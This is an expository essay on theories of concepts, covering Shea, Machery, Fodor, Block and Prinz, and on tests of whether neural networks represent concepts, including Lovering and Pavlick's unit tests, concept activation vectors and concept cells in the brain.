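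Shea models this on route planning. An animal's place cells normally respond to its location, but the brain can temporarily disconnect them from the senses, run through possible routes and then reconnect them to guide movement. Shea calls a representation that can do this a "plug and play" device. Concepts have an extra connection. One end plugs into a thought, where the concept combines freely with others, and the other end plugs into the special-purpose systems. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, asks readers to imagine a skiing crab in a graduation gown. Nobody has seen one, but by combining the concepts we can work out what the crab is doing with its claws and whether the gown is flapping.

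It is hard to explain how the two ends work together. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same concepts, yet we imagine different scenes. *Predication as Structural Representation*, a commentary on the book, describes the general puzzle that concepts combine with few constraints, while the simulations they trigger are much more constrained. In his 2022 paper, Shea tentatively suggests that our stored information about dogs has a dimension for doing versus undergoing, so that the first sentence activates information about biting dogs and the second about bitten ones. There is little direct evidence so far that the brain does this.

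Some of Shea's critics think the brain's language system does the combining. If they are right, free recombination belongs primarily to words. In his reply, published in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea treats this as an open empirical question. One commentator also asked whether an AI system could have concepts if it had no special-purpose systems to connect to. Shea answered that "concept" is a theoretical term that people can define in many ways. That seems fair, but it means a representation excluded by his definition may still do much of what concepts do.

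Shea's account also affects the test of stability across contexts, which asks whether the same vehicle keeps the same content. According to a 2026 review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Shea counts two labels in working memory as the same concept if they connect to the same lasting body of information, even when the labels are different vehicles. A concept could then persist even if its vehicle changed completely.

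### Two questions under one word

Philosophers mostly want to know what makes a thought a thought *about* dogs, while psychologists mostly want to explain how people recognise dogs and draw conclusions about them. Machery (2009), in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, argues that many disputes between the two groups are empty because they are answering different questions. His example is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's review of a standard psychology textbook on concepts. Fodor wrote about what concepts are and what it is to have one: "Just about everything that current cognitive science says ..." Machery thinks the psychologists were not trying to answer Fodor's question.

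The two questions can have different answers even for one person. Suppose a man believes that people can get arthritis in their muscles, though it affects only joints. A psychologist wants to know why he misdiagnoses his sore thigh, and his false belief explains that. But for him to be wrong about *arthritis*, his thought must refer to arthritis, and a philosopher wants to know why it does despite the false belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the two by calling the representation a "concept" and the information a person associates with it a "conception".

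Machery defines concepts in the psychologist's sense. A concept of dogs is a body of information about dogs, stored in long-term memory, that most or all higher mental processes use by default to make judgements about dogs. It probably includes the fact that dogs bark, but probably not the fact that a dog called Laika went into space, because most people recall this only when something prompts them. The definition also excludes information that only one process uses, such as our implicit knowledge of grammar. It reflects psychologists' usual assumption that we use the same knowledge to recognise a dog, to predict what it will do and to understand the word "dog". Psychologists disagree about how stable this default knowledge is from one occasion to the next.

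Having defined concepts this way, Machery argues that psychology should stop talking about them, because experiments support three different kinds of default knowledge. A *prototype* is statistical knowledge of what members of a category are typically like, *exemplars* are memories of particular members, and a *theory*, in this sense, is knowledge of causes and functions. For example, many findings about how people generalise from one category to another fit prototypes or exemplars, but experts on trees often reason from causal mechanisms.

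These could all be parts of one concept, so Machery gives two signs that pieces of information belong to different concepts. One is that retrieving one piece doesn't make the other easier to retrieve. The other is that they lead to conflicting judgements and the person treats both as equally authoritative. Most people expect grandmothers to have grey hair, but they drop this expectation when they meet a young grandmother, so it can belong to the same concept as the definition. But in a study by Machery and Seppälä, between 20 and 80 per cent of participants, depending on the pair, accepted both of two apparently contradictory sentences, such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit." Machery concludes that we often have several concepts of one thing, and that these kinds of concept have too little in common for "concept" to be a useful scientific category.

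The tomato result is weaker than it looks because the phrase "in a sense" invites people to look for two senses. Participants may have been thinking of both the botanical and the culinary meaning of "fruit". Machery allows that there are other explanations. Critics also reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a category can be useful to science because of what its members do, even if they work differently. Sundials and quartz watches, for example, have little in common physically, but both are clocks. The case for dropping the word "concept" applies only to bodies of information, so someone who uses the word for a single representation that gives access to all three kinds can accept Machery's evidence and keep it.

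### Fodor's atoms

Fodor's answer to the philosopher's question was *conceptual atomism*, the view that the concept a single word expresses usually has no internal structure that affects its meaning. On this view, DOG refers to dogs because of its causal connection to them, not because it contains ANIMAL and BARKS. Concepts for phrases, such as BROWN DOG, do have parts.

One argument for atoms is that the alternatives have done badly. If concepts had definitions as parts, philosophers should have found more of them by now. They still can't agree on a definition of knowledge, more than sixty years after Edmund Gettier's counterexamples to "justified true belief". Prototypes don't combine properly. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, but they don't expect this of pets or of fish in general. "Chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday" has no prototype, yet we understand it immediately.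 Atoms avoid this problem because each one contributes only what it refers to. They also explain how two people with very different beliefs about dogs can both be thinking about dogs.

Atomism makes learning hard to explain. Fodor argued in 1975 that learning a concept means forming and testing hypotheses about what it applies to. We can learn a complex concept this way by assembling it from parts we already have. But if DOG has no parts, the correct hypothesis is "it applies to dogs", and we can't think that without already having DOG. Fodor concluded that nearly all concepts expressed by single words must be innate, but almost nobody else accepted this.

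One solution is to give the concepts parts. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) describes Siskind's model of word learning, in which a child starts with a few primitives and builds the rest from them. LIFT(x, y) becomes CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)), meaning that x causes y to go up. LIFT can then be learned, but it is no longer an atom. In 2008 Fodor suggested instead that people acquire concepts through a biological process that is neither learning nor the unfolding of something innate. This is hard to believe of a concept like PURGATORY, which people acquire by understanding sermons and books. An atomist's best option is probably to explain how someone can create a new mental symbol and connect it to something in the world without first defining it, as several philosophers have tried to do.

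### Concepts as perceptual records

The philosopher Jesse Prinz and the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou defend a modern version of Hume's view that ideas derive from experience. Prinz holds that all human concepts are "copies or combinations of copies of perceptual representations". On this view, thinking of a hammer means re-enacting, from stored records, some of the brain activity involved in seeing or gripping one. Barsalou adds that we construct concepts in working memory to suit each occasion. Like Fodor, Prinz thinks that causal connections determine what a concept refers to. He and Fodor disagree mainly about the vehicle, the kind of representation that carries a concept's content.

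Many experiments show that perceptual and motor processing affects how people think with concepts, and brain scans show activity in or near perceptual and motor areas when people understand words. Machery argues that this evidence doesn't establish Prinz and Barsalou's view that concepts consist of perceptual representations. The activity is often next to the perceptual areas instead of in them. Opponents of the view also accept that we use images for some tasks, such as counting the windows in our own home, so finding imagery in a task doesn't show that concepts consist of it.

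A more direct test is whether a concept survives the loss of the supposed record. Some patients have lost the relevant motor abilities, along with the motor activity that other people show when they think of a hammer. They can still name a hammer and say what it is for, so at least the motor record is not essential to the concept. A weaker view could still be true, that perceptual records are one of several things a concept gives access to.

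Abstract concepts such as ENTROPY and NINETEEN are another problem, because it is hard to find perceptual records for them. Prinz once suggested that the concept OR is based on feelings of hesitation, but people often use "or" without hesitating, and they often hesitate over a single option.

### Testing neural networks against Fodor's criteria

These accounts were all written about minds, but researchers can apply some of them to neural networks. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that a network component represents a concept only if it plays the functional role of one. On this view, being active where the concept appears, as measured by the overlap scores of Bau and colleagues, is not enough. Lovering and Pavlick devised tests for a concept's functional role in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022).

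Lovering and Pavlick started from five conditions that Fodor set out in 1998. Concepts are causes and effects in the mind, they apply to things in the world, they are constituents of thoughts and of other concepts, people learn many of them, and different people can share them. Lovering and Pavlick left out learning, because nobody doubts that networks learn, and turned the rest into four tests.

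Lovering and Pavlick used images of simple shapes that varied in layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and outline (clean or fuzzy). The combinations gave 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 classes, each with a made-up name. A "dax", for example, is made of clean ovals in a horizontal layout. They tested five image networks, three of which had already been trained on large collections of images. They used linear decoders to predict the class and each of the three properties from a network's final activations. To remove a property, they found the direction that best separated its values and set the activations along that direction to zero.

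The researchers first tested whether the right visual properties determined the networks' answers. They changed only one property of an image at a time, and the networks named about 98 per cent of the images correctly. In a harder version, they trained the networks on images in which 99 per cent of each class shared a colour specific to that class, then broke the link between colour and class. The pretrained networks still got about 75 per cent right, compared with 5.6 per cent by chance.

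Next they checked whether a property had the same representation when it was combined with different properties. They trained a decoder to recognise "vertical" in some classes and tested it on classes it had not seen. It did well after training on 15 of the 18 classes. When the training images included only one class for each value, accuracy was still about 75 per cent. Third, they tested whether they could remove one property without damaging the others. After they removed layout, the layout decoder did no better than guessing, while the decoders for shape and outline mostly still worked. They counted both tests as passed, though in the harder setting removing one property sometimes damaged another.

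All five networks failed the fourth test, which was about causation. If a network identifies a dax partly by its horizontal layout, removing the layout information should leave it unable to distinguish a dax from a class that differs only in layout. But the class decoder still distinguished them far better than chance. Lovering and Pavlick could decode layout and remove it separately, but the class decoder didn't seem to depend on it.

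Suppose, for example, that the activations for a dax are (1, 1, 1), where the first number tracks the horizontal layout, the second the oval shape, and the third "dax" as a whole. Removing layout gives (0, 1, 1). A decoder that reads layout from the first number can no longer detect it, but one that reads the class from the third number still outputs "dax". Removing the third number as well would destroy the class decoder's information about both shape and layout. This fits another of their results, that removing more directions worsened performance for every property, including the ones they were trying to preserve.

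The failure may mean that the networks store the whole class as a separate symbol, as in this example. But the removal method may also have missed some of the layout information, since it removed only one direction and only from the final activations. The parts might also have their causal effect in earlier layers. In those layers, Lovering and Pavlick found that the properties could be decoded before the classes could, as one would expect if the network built the classes from the properties. But the decoders for properties and for classes made different mistakes on individual images until the last layer, which does not support a direct link.

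It is also debatable how much the test would have troubled Fodor. If "dax" is an ordinary word, atomism says that its concept should not have OVAL and HORIZONTAL as parts. The test is fairer if "dax" is short for the phrase "clean horizontal ovals". Even then, the phrase only lists properties, so the test leaves out cases where order matters, such as the difference between "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

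Later research has made the causal question easier to answer, mostly in networks that process text or games. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes experiments on Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of each square on the board, and when they changed it, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. Lovering and Pavlick looked for this result and did not find it.

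The result of a removal test can depend on what is removed. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) examined a language model with a unit that distinguishes grammatical words like "the" from words like "dog". Removing that unit had almost no effect on the model's predictions, because many other units carried the same information. Removing the whole direction for this distinction damaged predictions 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. Lovering and Pavlick removed directions rather than single units, but their results could have been misleading in much the same way if the information was spread over several directions.

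*A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (2026) describes the closest successor to their tests. It distinguishes whether researchers can recover a representation from a network from whether the network uses it. The experimenters tried the method on 41 cases where they knew the answer, including 34 in which the representation had no causal role. Treating recovery as proof of use gave 13 false positives, while the full method gave one and missed none of the real cases. They then applied the method to T5, a language model trained to translate sentences into a formal code, and found that the model uses representations that tie each participant to its role. Roles distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so this finding goes beyond the lists of properties in the 2022 tests.

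These results make it hard to argue that networks in general never use their readable representations, but they don't show what the five image networks were doing. A representation can also have causal effects without recombining as freely as a human concept, and *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that networks still lack human-like recombination.

| Criterion | What it requires | What it excludes |
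|---|---|---|
| Generality Constraint (Evans) | Free recombination with every suitable partner | States that occur only in fixed combinations |
| Stimulus-independence (Camp) | Many recombined thoughts, without direct confrontation with what they represent | Representations that only respond to a present stimulus |
| Part of deliberate thought (Shea) | Free recombination in conscious deliberation | Categories confined to one special-purpose system, such as speech sounds |
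| Default knowledge (Machery) | Use by default in most higher mental processes | Knowledge of grammar, and facts that people recall only when prompted |
| Atomism (Fodor) | Reference through a causal connection to the world, and a causal role in thought | Definitions and prototypes as parts of a single word's concept |
| Perceptual records (Prinz and Barsalou) | Vehicles copied from perception or action | Symbols in a separate, non-perceptual code |

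## Do edge and texture detectors deserve the name concept?

Neural network researchers use "concept" for stripes and redness as well as for dogs and cars. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, repeats the usual account of a network that sorts pictures of cats, dogs and cows, in which the first layers detect "low-level concepts" such as colours and textures, the middle layers detect eyes, ears and fur, and the last layer detects animals. Most of the philosophers' criteria would rule out the colours and textures as concepts, and some would rule out the animals too.

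### What the loose use is good for

The loose use of "concept" lets researchers apply the same test to any property at any layer. In a method called *testing with concept activation vectors*, a researcher collects pictures that share a property, such as stripes, along with random pictures for comparison. The researcher finds the direction in a layer's activations that best separates the two sets, then measures how well it lines up with the direction for a class, such as zebras. The method's developers could identify colours and shapes accurately in early layers, while more complex properties, such as a person's gender, were easier to identify in later ones. Researchers can use the method to test whether a network relies on stripes to recognise zebras without first deciding whether it can think about stripes.

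Räz also gives the loose use some philosophical backing. On his undemanding view, having a concept means having certain abilities. A concept has an extension, the set of things it applies to, and a meaning, which includes its links to other concepts, such as the link between cats and fur. Networks seem to learn some of these links without being taught them. For example, Bau and colleagues found that a network trained to label scenes had developed an aeroplane detector, which helped it recognise both airfields and hangars. A fur detector that helps a network recognise both cats and dogs would likewise have a little meaning in this sense.

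It is hard to establish which concept a network has learned. The methods identify concepts through examples, and Räz objects that any set of examples fits more than one concept. A network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars where we see a plane. Both descriptions fit the same region of the same photographs, so an overlap score can't distinguish them. Similarly, striped pictures also contain repetition, strong contrast and many edges at the same angle, so a direction that separates them from random pictures might track any of these.

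Räz suggests combining several detection methods and testing them on synthetic images. *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?* (Räz 2022), an earlier version of the argument, compares this to a practice in population biology, where agreement between several imperfect methods counts for more than the result of any one. Synthetic images should help most with edge detectors, because it is easy to draw an edge and vary only its tilt or contrast, but much harder to draw an airplane without also drawing a shiny tube. Even perfect agreement between methods would only establish what a detector tracks, not whether it plays the role of a concept.

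### Tied to the stimulus and confined to perception

An edge-detecting cell normally fires only while there is an edge in front of the eye. Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, thinks this kind of dependence distinguishes perception from cognition in general. Light on the retina sustains vision, which is why we can't see in the dark, although we can still think and remember. Beck's test concerns what keeps a state going, not what starts it. If you look at Times Square and judge that it is crowded, you can keep that judgement after you close your eyes, but you can't keep seeing the crowd. By this test, an edge detector in ordinary use belongs to perception. It also fails Camp's requirement that a thinker be able to represent things without being confronted with them.

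A detector can also sort the world into neat categories that only perception uses. Shea's example was speech sounds, and Block's *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) describes the evidence. In one experiment, listeners heard sounds that varied in 14 steps along a single acoustic dimension, the gap between two frequency bands. They heard about steps 5 to 8 as /d/, lower steps as /b/, and higher steps as /g/. The sounds within the /d/ range seemed to be examples of the same consonant, though not identical. People are generally faster and more accurate at telling two speech sounds apart when they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary.

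Infants hear these categories too, but according to Block, only people who have studied some linguistics have the concept of a phoneme. Those people can wonder, for instance, whether another language has a /d/. If Shea and Block are right, a representation can group many different stimuli together without being a concept.

Learning categories can also change how the visual system represents edges. Block describes an experiment in which Ester and colleagues trained people to sort tilted lines into two groups on either side of an arbitrary boundary. Brain scans then showed that representations of tilt in early visual areas had shifted away from the boundary. This change in low-level vision doesn't by itself make a tilt detector an element of thought, just as hearing /d/ doesn't by itself give a listener the concept of a phoneme.

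### Dretske's analog and digital information

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished perception from thought by how specific their information is. A state carries the information that something is green in *digital* form if it carries nothing more specific about the thing's colour, and in *analog* form if it also specifies, say, the exact shade. E. J. Green illustrates this in *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* with a leopard lying in the grass. In a sentence about the scene, the word "green" stands for green in general, and we could reuse it in a sentence about a tree. In a photograph, the parts that show that the grass is green also show its shade.

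Dretske thought that perception delivers information as a photograph does, with extra detail that we discard to form concepts. He pointed out that we can distinguish hundreds of colours by sight but have only a few dozen categories for thinking about them. An edge filter fits his description of perception. The 3-by-3 filter described earlier gives 3 for a sharp vertical edge and 1.2 for a faint one, so its output can't indicate an edge to a later stage without also carrying some information about the edge's contrast.

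But a simple threshold can make information digital. If a later neuron outputs 1 when the filter's output is above 1, and 0 otherwise, both edges produce a 1 and the difference in contrast is lost. Few people would say that this threshold turns an edge detector into a concept. Object detectors don't clearly meet Dretske's standard either, because a dog detector's activation is also a graded number, which may vary with the dog's size, pose and clarity.

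A representation's activity can vary by degree even when its content doesn't. Gross, in *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, notes that a representation of /b/ can be more or less active without representing a sound as more or less of a /b/. The activity might reflect how likely it is that the sound was a /b/. Dretske's distinction captures the way concepts leave out detail, but it doesn't separate representations of edges from representations of dogs.

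### Recombination within vision

Detectors recombine within vision, although critics of the loose use of "concept" often say they don't. An edge detector helps an animal see many arrangements of edges that it has never seen before. Similarly, Block accepts that an infant who can see a red square above a blue circle can also see a blue square above a red circle. He denies that this makes the infant's representation of red a concept, because he thinks concepts must play a role in reasoning.

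Edge detectors seem unable to combine with representations outside vision. A parent can think that the edges of a table are dangerous for a toddler, a thought that combines edges with danger and with the future. Nothing we know about the cells that respond to edges suggests that they can combine with representations of danger in this way.

### Faces, causes and snakes

Block doesn't count even detectors for faces or dogs as concepts, because he thinks all perception is *nonconceptual*, meaning that concepts play no part in fixing its content. In his view we literally see faces, numbers of things and one object causing another to move, without having to infer them from simpler properties such as colours and lines. But he thinks the representations involved are perceptual categories, not concepts.

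Part of Block's argument is that seeing faces works much like seeing colours. After people stare at grey, other colours look slightly more extreme, and after they stare at a neutral face, other faces look more fearful or more like the opposite of fearful. Block would also expect perception, if it contained concepts, to combine them with "not" and "or", as thought does. We can think that something is not red, or that it is either red or green, but we can't see it as not red or as red-or-green.

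Mandelbaum (2024), in a review of Ned Block's *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, replies that how things look may not reveal what visual processing uses. For example, we don't see probabilities, but he thinks the visual system uses them. Green adds that perception could use some concepts but not others, such as RED but not OR. Both replies have force, because the absence of "or" from visual experience is weak evidence about which other representations vision uses.

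Mandelbaum thinks perception produces *basic-level* concepts, which come from the middle of a hierarchy of kinds, such as BIRD rather than ANIMAL or HOODED WARBLER. In experiments, people could detect a described kind of picture in a rapid series of 12, each shown for only 13 milliseconds. Block replied that people failed at this speed when a pattern of lines and edges followed the pictures. Mandelbaum answered that they succeeded at 27 milliseconds with geometric patterns and at 53 with coloured lines, which is still very fast. Recognition therefore needs little input, but a fast response need not involve a concept.

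He also argues that a snake detector would be of little use if it registered only snake-like shapes, since we need to avoid snakes. But a frog that snaps at small dark moving spots catches enough flies to feed itself, whether or not it has a concept of a fly. A representation that triggers a jump away from snake-like things could be just as useful.

Block's position on high-level perception also has weaknesses. He admits that he has no direct argument that the perception of number and causation is nonconceptual, and that his findings about colour don't settle the matter for faces or objects. He also thinks perceptual representations are *iconic*, which means that degrees of difference among them mirror degrees of difference in the world, as the height of mercury in a thermometer mirrors temperature. Gross sees a tension here, because being a face seems to be all or nothing. Gross suggests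 that Block could drop the requirement that differences come in degrees and say only that perceptual categories have places in an ordered space, though it isn't clear what space a general category like "object" would belong to.

Genuine concepts can also represent low-level properties such as colour. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes Irene Pepperberg's tests of a parrot called Alex, who had to answer questions about whether objects, including ones he had never encountered, were the same or different in colour, shape and other respects. The philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels argue that having a concept of one colour requires having a concept of a contrasting colour, plus concepts of two contrasting properties of another type, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colours. They think Alex met this standard. If they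 and Block are both right, a parrot can have a concept of red while a person's visual representation of a face is not a concept. In that case, a representation's height in the hierarchy doesn't determine whether it is a concept.

### Infants who see colour

Block's main evidence for perceptual categories that aren't concepts comes from infants aged about 6 to 11 months. From around four months, infants move their eyes to a coloured patch faster when the background belongs to a different colour category than when it is another shade of the same colour, even if the two differences are equal in size. Infants bored with one colour also regain interest when they see a colour from another category, but not another shade from the same one. Using this method, Skelton and colleagues found five categories, roughly red, yellow, green, blue and purple.

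Yet infants of this age often seem not to use colour when they form expectations. In experiments by Teresa Wilcox, an object passed behind a screen barely wide enough to hide it, and a different object came out. Infants aged four and a half months looked longer when a box went in and a ball came out. Infants did not look longer when a red ball went in and a green one came out until eleven and a half months. In another study, 12-month-olds who had to remember a hidden object for about four seconds looked longer if its shape had changed, but not if its colour had. Block concludes that younger infants see colour categories without normally using any concept of colour.

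Green argues that both halves of this argument are unproven. The boredom experiments test infants' memory of a colour as well as their perception of it. The eye-movement results could also be explained by the *perceptual magnet* hypothesis, that vision pulls each shade towards a few focal shades. For example, if there were focal shades at 20 and 40 on some scale of hue, vision might move every shade a quarter of the way towards the nearer one.

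| Actual shades | Actual difference | Perceived shades | Perceived difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 and 28 | 4 | 23 and 26 | 3 |
| 28 and 32 | 4 | 26 and 34 | 8 |

The shades on either side of the midpoint look much further apart, although no state in this system stands for blue in general. Adults show a similar bias. When Bae and colleagues asked people to match a coloured square to a colour wheel, the answers shifted towards the best examples of named colours, even while the square was still visible. The results fit the magnet hypothesis, but also a model with explicit categories.

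The other half of Block's argument depends on a contrast between colour and shape, but that contrast may come from how noticeable the changes were. Kaldy and Blaser first measured which differences in colour and shape were equally likely to attract a 9-month-old's first look. They then used these matched differences to test another group of 9-month-olds, hiding an object behind a screen for two seconds and revealing it with its colour or shape changed. The infants looked longer after either change, and their reaction to colour lasted for more trials. Woods and Wilcox found that infants of seven and a half months also reacted to a colour change when the brightness changed with it.

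Infants may notice a colour change without finding it important, since an object's apparent colour often changes when it moves into shadow. Wilcox found that they reacted to colour after watching a red cup pour salt and a green cup pound a peg. Block thinks this training may have made them notice colour for the first time, while Green thinks it is simpler to suppose that they already had colour concepts, which the training prompted them to use. Kaldy and Blaser's experiment is the bigger problem for Block because it involved no such training. But it doesn't prove that infants have colour concepts either, because looking longer at a surprising object may not require concepts.

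A stroke patient provides better evidence that colour categories and colour concepts are separate. The man, a former car-paint expert, could give the typical colours of 16 out of 20 familiar objects, but he was severely impaired at naming the colours he saw. He sometimes worked out that a sample was red by reasoning that it was the colour of blood. He could still judge which pairs of colours belonged to the same category, scoring at the low end of the normal range, and his success at this did not predict his success at naming. He seems to have kept his colour categories and much of his knowledge about colours but lost the usual link between them. This is one patient, and naming a colour is not the same as thinking about it, but the case suggests that seeing red and thinking about red use different representations.

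### Imagery without a stimulus

Visual imagery blurs the border between detectors and thought. People can work out whether a sofa will fit through a doorway by picturing it, and Beck notes that imagery and vision share many mechanisms. Brain scans have often shown activity in early visual areas when people imagine something with their eyes closed, although results vary between tasks. Block cites a 2017 review of working memory, which concluded that sensory areas hold low-level details while prefrontal areas hold abstract categories. People therefore seem to use some low-level representations to think about things that are no longer in view.

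Beck concludes that one capacity can belong to both perception and cognition, much as the US vice president belongs to both the executive and the legislative branches. We may use the same capacity to see a sofa's outline and to imagine it, with a stimulus sustaining it only when we see the sofa. If so, whether a detector is tied to a stimulus depends on how the brain is using it at the time, so being tied to one can't permanently exclude the detector from thought.

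But something can take part in thought without being a concept. Beck argues that much animal cognition involves no concepts. The long-tailed hummingbird, for example, times its visits to distant flowers to match how fast their nectar refills. Beck thinks it does this by combining approximate quantities, such as rates and durations, without anything resembling a sentence. An imagined edge might contribute to human thinking in a similarly limited way. On Shea's account, the concept would do the combining and the visual system would only supply the picture.

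The philosopher George Berkeley suggested how an image alone might serve as a concept. Someone can use an image of an isosceles triangle to think about triangles in general, provided they ignore that two of its sides are equal. Block replies that later processes need a signal for when to ignore this. If that signal is part of the representation, then the image used for general thought differs from the image used for seeing. In a network, the signal could be one extra number in the list of activations. Block doesn't regard this as a proof, and says the choice between descriptions may depend on which is more useful.

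### Abstraction in layers

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses networks to defend the empiricist view that general ideas come from experience. Boge reports Buckner's claim that networks form category representations, or "conceptualizations", through what he calls *transformational abstraction*. Locke thought the mind forms general ideas by abstracting from particular cases, but it was never clear how. On Buckner's account, a layered network abstracts by repeatedly transforming its input until differences such as position and pose no longer matter. Pooling the outputs of an edge filter is a small step in this process, and a detector that responds to dogs in any pose results from many such steps.

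This means that an edge detector and a dog detector differ only in degree, and it gives empiricists a mechanism they had lacked. But abstraction alone doesn't produce something a system can think with. Through abstraction, listeners hear many different sounds as /d/, yet most can't think about /d/. Newen and Bartels also require more than grouping stimuli that look or sound alike, so they emphasize Alex's ability to compare objects in different respects.

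### Working stand-ins

Boge proposes that networks have *functional concept proxies*, which play the same causal role as concepts in some tasks but not in others. For example, a network's proxy for DOG might do everything the concept would do in sorting photographs, but fail in a slightly different task that depends on knowing how dogs relate to legs or fur.

Boge has two reasons for not calling these proxies concepts. The first is that some philosophers think mental representation requires consciousness, and there is little evidence that networks are conscious. The second, to which he gives more weight, is that people can keep enriching a concept by connecting it to others, as biology students do when they learn about epigenetics, whereas training usually adjusts a network to meet one fixed objective. He allows that it might be easier to defend attributing real concepts to networks with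 several types of input.

This definition of a proxy is deliberately permissive. Boge accepts that an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for PERSON, although the door's designers built it in, whereas deep networks develop their own. By this standard, a stripe detector could be a proxy for STRIPED when the task is sorting fabrics, but not when it is deciding whether a striped shirt is suitable for a funeral. Since almost any useful detector is a proxy for something, the term is informative only if researchers specify the tasks. Doing so is still better than saying that a network "has the concept of stripes", which leaves the tasks open.

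### The word and the facts

This dispute is partly about what the word "concept" means, as Block acknowledges. Some people call every perceptual category a concept, and others use the word even more broadly. People who agree about how a stripe detector works can still disagree about whether it is a concept if some use Räz's ability-based definition and others use Shea's requirement of deliberate thought. The loose use is harmless unless someone then infers that a network with a stripe detector can reason about stripes.

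It is a factual question whether a system uses the same state to detect a property and to reason about it. The stroke patient's case suggests that the two states are separate for colour, while evidence from imagery suggests that they overlap for outlines and shapes. It is also a factual question whether vision contains explicit colour categories or only a bias towards focal shades, and the experiments so far don't settle it.

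In the strict sense of "concept", edge and texture detectors don't qualify on present evidence, because nobody has shown that they combine freely with representations from outside perception. The dog detectors in a network like InceptionV1, which only classifies photographs, don't qualify either, for the same reason.

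## Are the units single cells, directions or patterns?

In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception, in which a single cell could represent a unit of thought. He thought that what we perceive at any moment corresponds to the activity of a few high-level cells out of a very large number, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word. The main rival view is that a unit is represented by a pattern of activity across many cells, each of which also takes part in other patterns. Barez and colleagues cite Geoffrey Hinton's work from 1986 as an early statement of this idea for artificial networks. Researchers studying these networks now mostly look for directions, in which a fixed weighting of many neurons represents what Barlow thought one cell could represent.

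### Grandmother cells and concept cells

Around 1969 the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told his students a story about a surgeon who finds and removes the thousands of cells in a patient's brain that respond only to his mother. The patient loses the concept of his mother, and the surgeon goes on to study grandmothers. The term "grandmother cell" came to mean a cell that responds to only one person or thing. Most neuroscientists used the term to mock the idea.

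In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported cells that came surprisingly close to it. Their participants were epilepsy patients whose surgeons were looking for the source of their seizures with electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a deep brain region essential for memory. One cell responded to several photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to dozens of pictures of other people, animals and buildings. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her masked as Catwoman, and her written name. A photograph and a written name look nothing alike, so this cell was not detecting a shape or a texture. Researchers now call such cells *concept cells*. They keep their content across pictures and names, but whether they also keep it when the person appears in a different situation is a separate question.

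The patient's concept of Jennifer Aniston was probably not stored in that one cell, because the researchers would have been very unlikely to find it. They recorded from about a thousand cells or small clusters of cells, in a region that has roughly a billion, and showed about a hundred pictures in a typical session. If only one cell responded to each person or thing, the chance of finding even one match would have been around one in ten thousand. They found many matches, so a large number of cells must respond to each person.

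Testing a cell with a hundred pictures also can't show that it responds to only one thing. Stephen Waydo and colleagues estimated in 2006 that a picture activates roughly half a per cent of the cells in the region, which would be millions of cells. If a person can recognise 10,000 to 30,000 things, the same estimate implies that each cell responds to 50 to 150 of them. The Jennifer Aniston cell later responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

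Selective firing doesn't reveal what a cell contributes. Nobody has shown that silencing one concept cell stops a person from thinking about Jennifer Aniston, and if the brain stored each concept in a single cell, it would lose a concept whenever one of those cells died.

A cell can look selective for one individual when its firing tracks a face's position along one direction in a space of possible faces. In 2017 Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded from face-responsive areas in macaques while showing them artificial faces that varied along 50 dimensions. Each cell's firing rose steadily along one direction in this space, much as a dot product would, and hardly changed between faces that differed only at right angles to that direction. Such a cell may fire most for one face in a small set of photographs, but a later stage would have to combine the firing of many cells to identify the face.

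### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Researchers can find out what an artificial neuron responds to by starting with a random image and adjusting it until the neuron's activity is as high as possible. In one image network, researchers did this three times for the same neuron, with slightly different starting points and settings. The resulting images suggested cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies, so a label based on only the first image would have been misleading.

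The 2018 Net2Vec study by Fong and Vedaldi, which located properties with weighted combinations of neurons, also measured how many neurons a property needs. In the fifth layer of AlexNet, which has 256 neurons, accuracy at deciding whether a picture contained a property levelled off at about 15 neurons for scenes and by about 50 for most other kinds of property. Performance at outlining the property peaked at about 8 neurons for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

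Neurons also served several properties at once, and about 15 per cent of those in the first layer were each the best single neuron for outlining at least 20 properties. Some of this apparent sharing is one property under several labels. One fifth-layer neuron, for example, helped to find sheep, horses and cows because it responded to the torsos of farm animals. The best single neuron did better than the combination for 8 to 24 per cent of properties, depending on the layer and task. But most of those properties had few example pictures or were very small in the image, which made the combinations hard to train.

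The direction found for a concept depends on the task that researchers use to find it, so replacing neurons with directions doesn't settle what the unit is. Fong and Vedaldi found two directions for "dog" in the same layer of the same network. The one for outlining dogs was closest to the direction for cats, as one would expect if it stood for a kind of animal. The one for deciding whether a picture contains a dog was closest to the direction for muzzles.

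The philosopher Timo Freiesleben concludes in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* that networks may well learn human concepts, but probably don't hold them in single components. In the network where Bau and colleagues found the most detectors, up to 37 components matched "airplane", and only about a quarter of the labelled properties matched any component. Removing a component reduced the network's accuracy on the category it affected most by only about 8 per cent on average, though by 50 per cent in one extreme case. Training methods that discourage neurons from specialising in one category can improve a network's performance.

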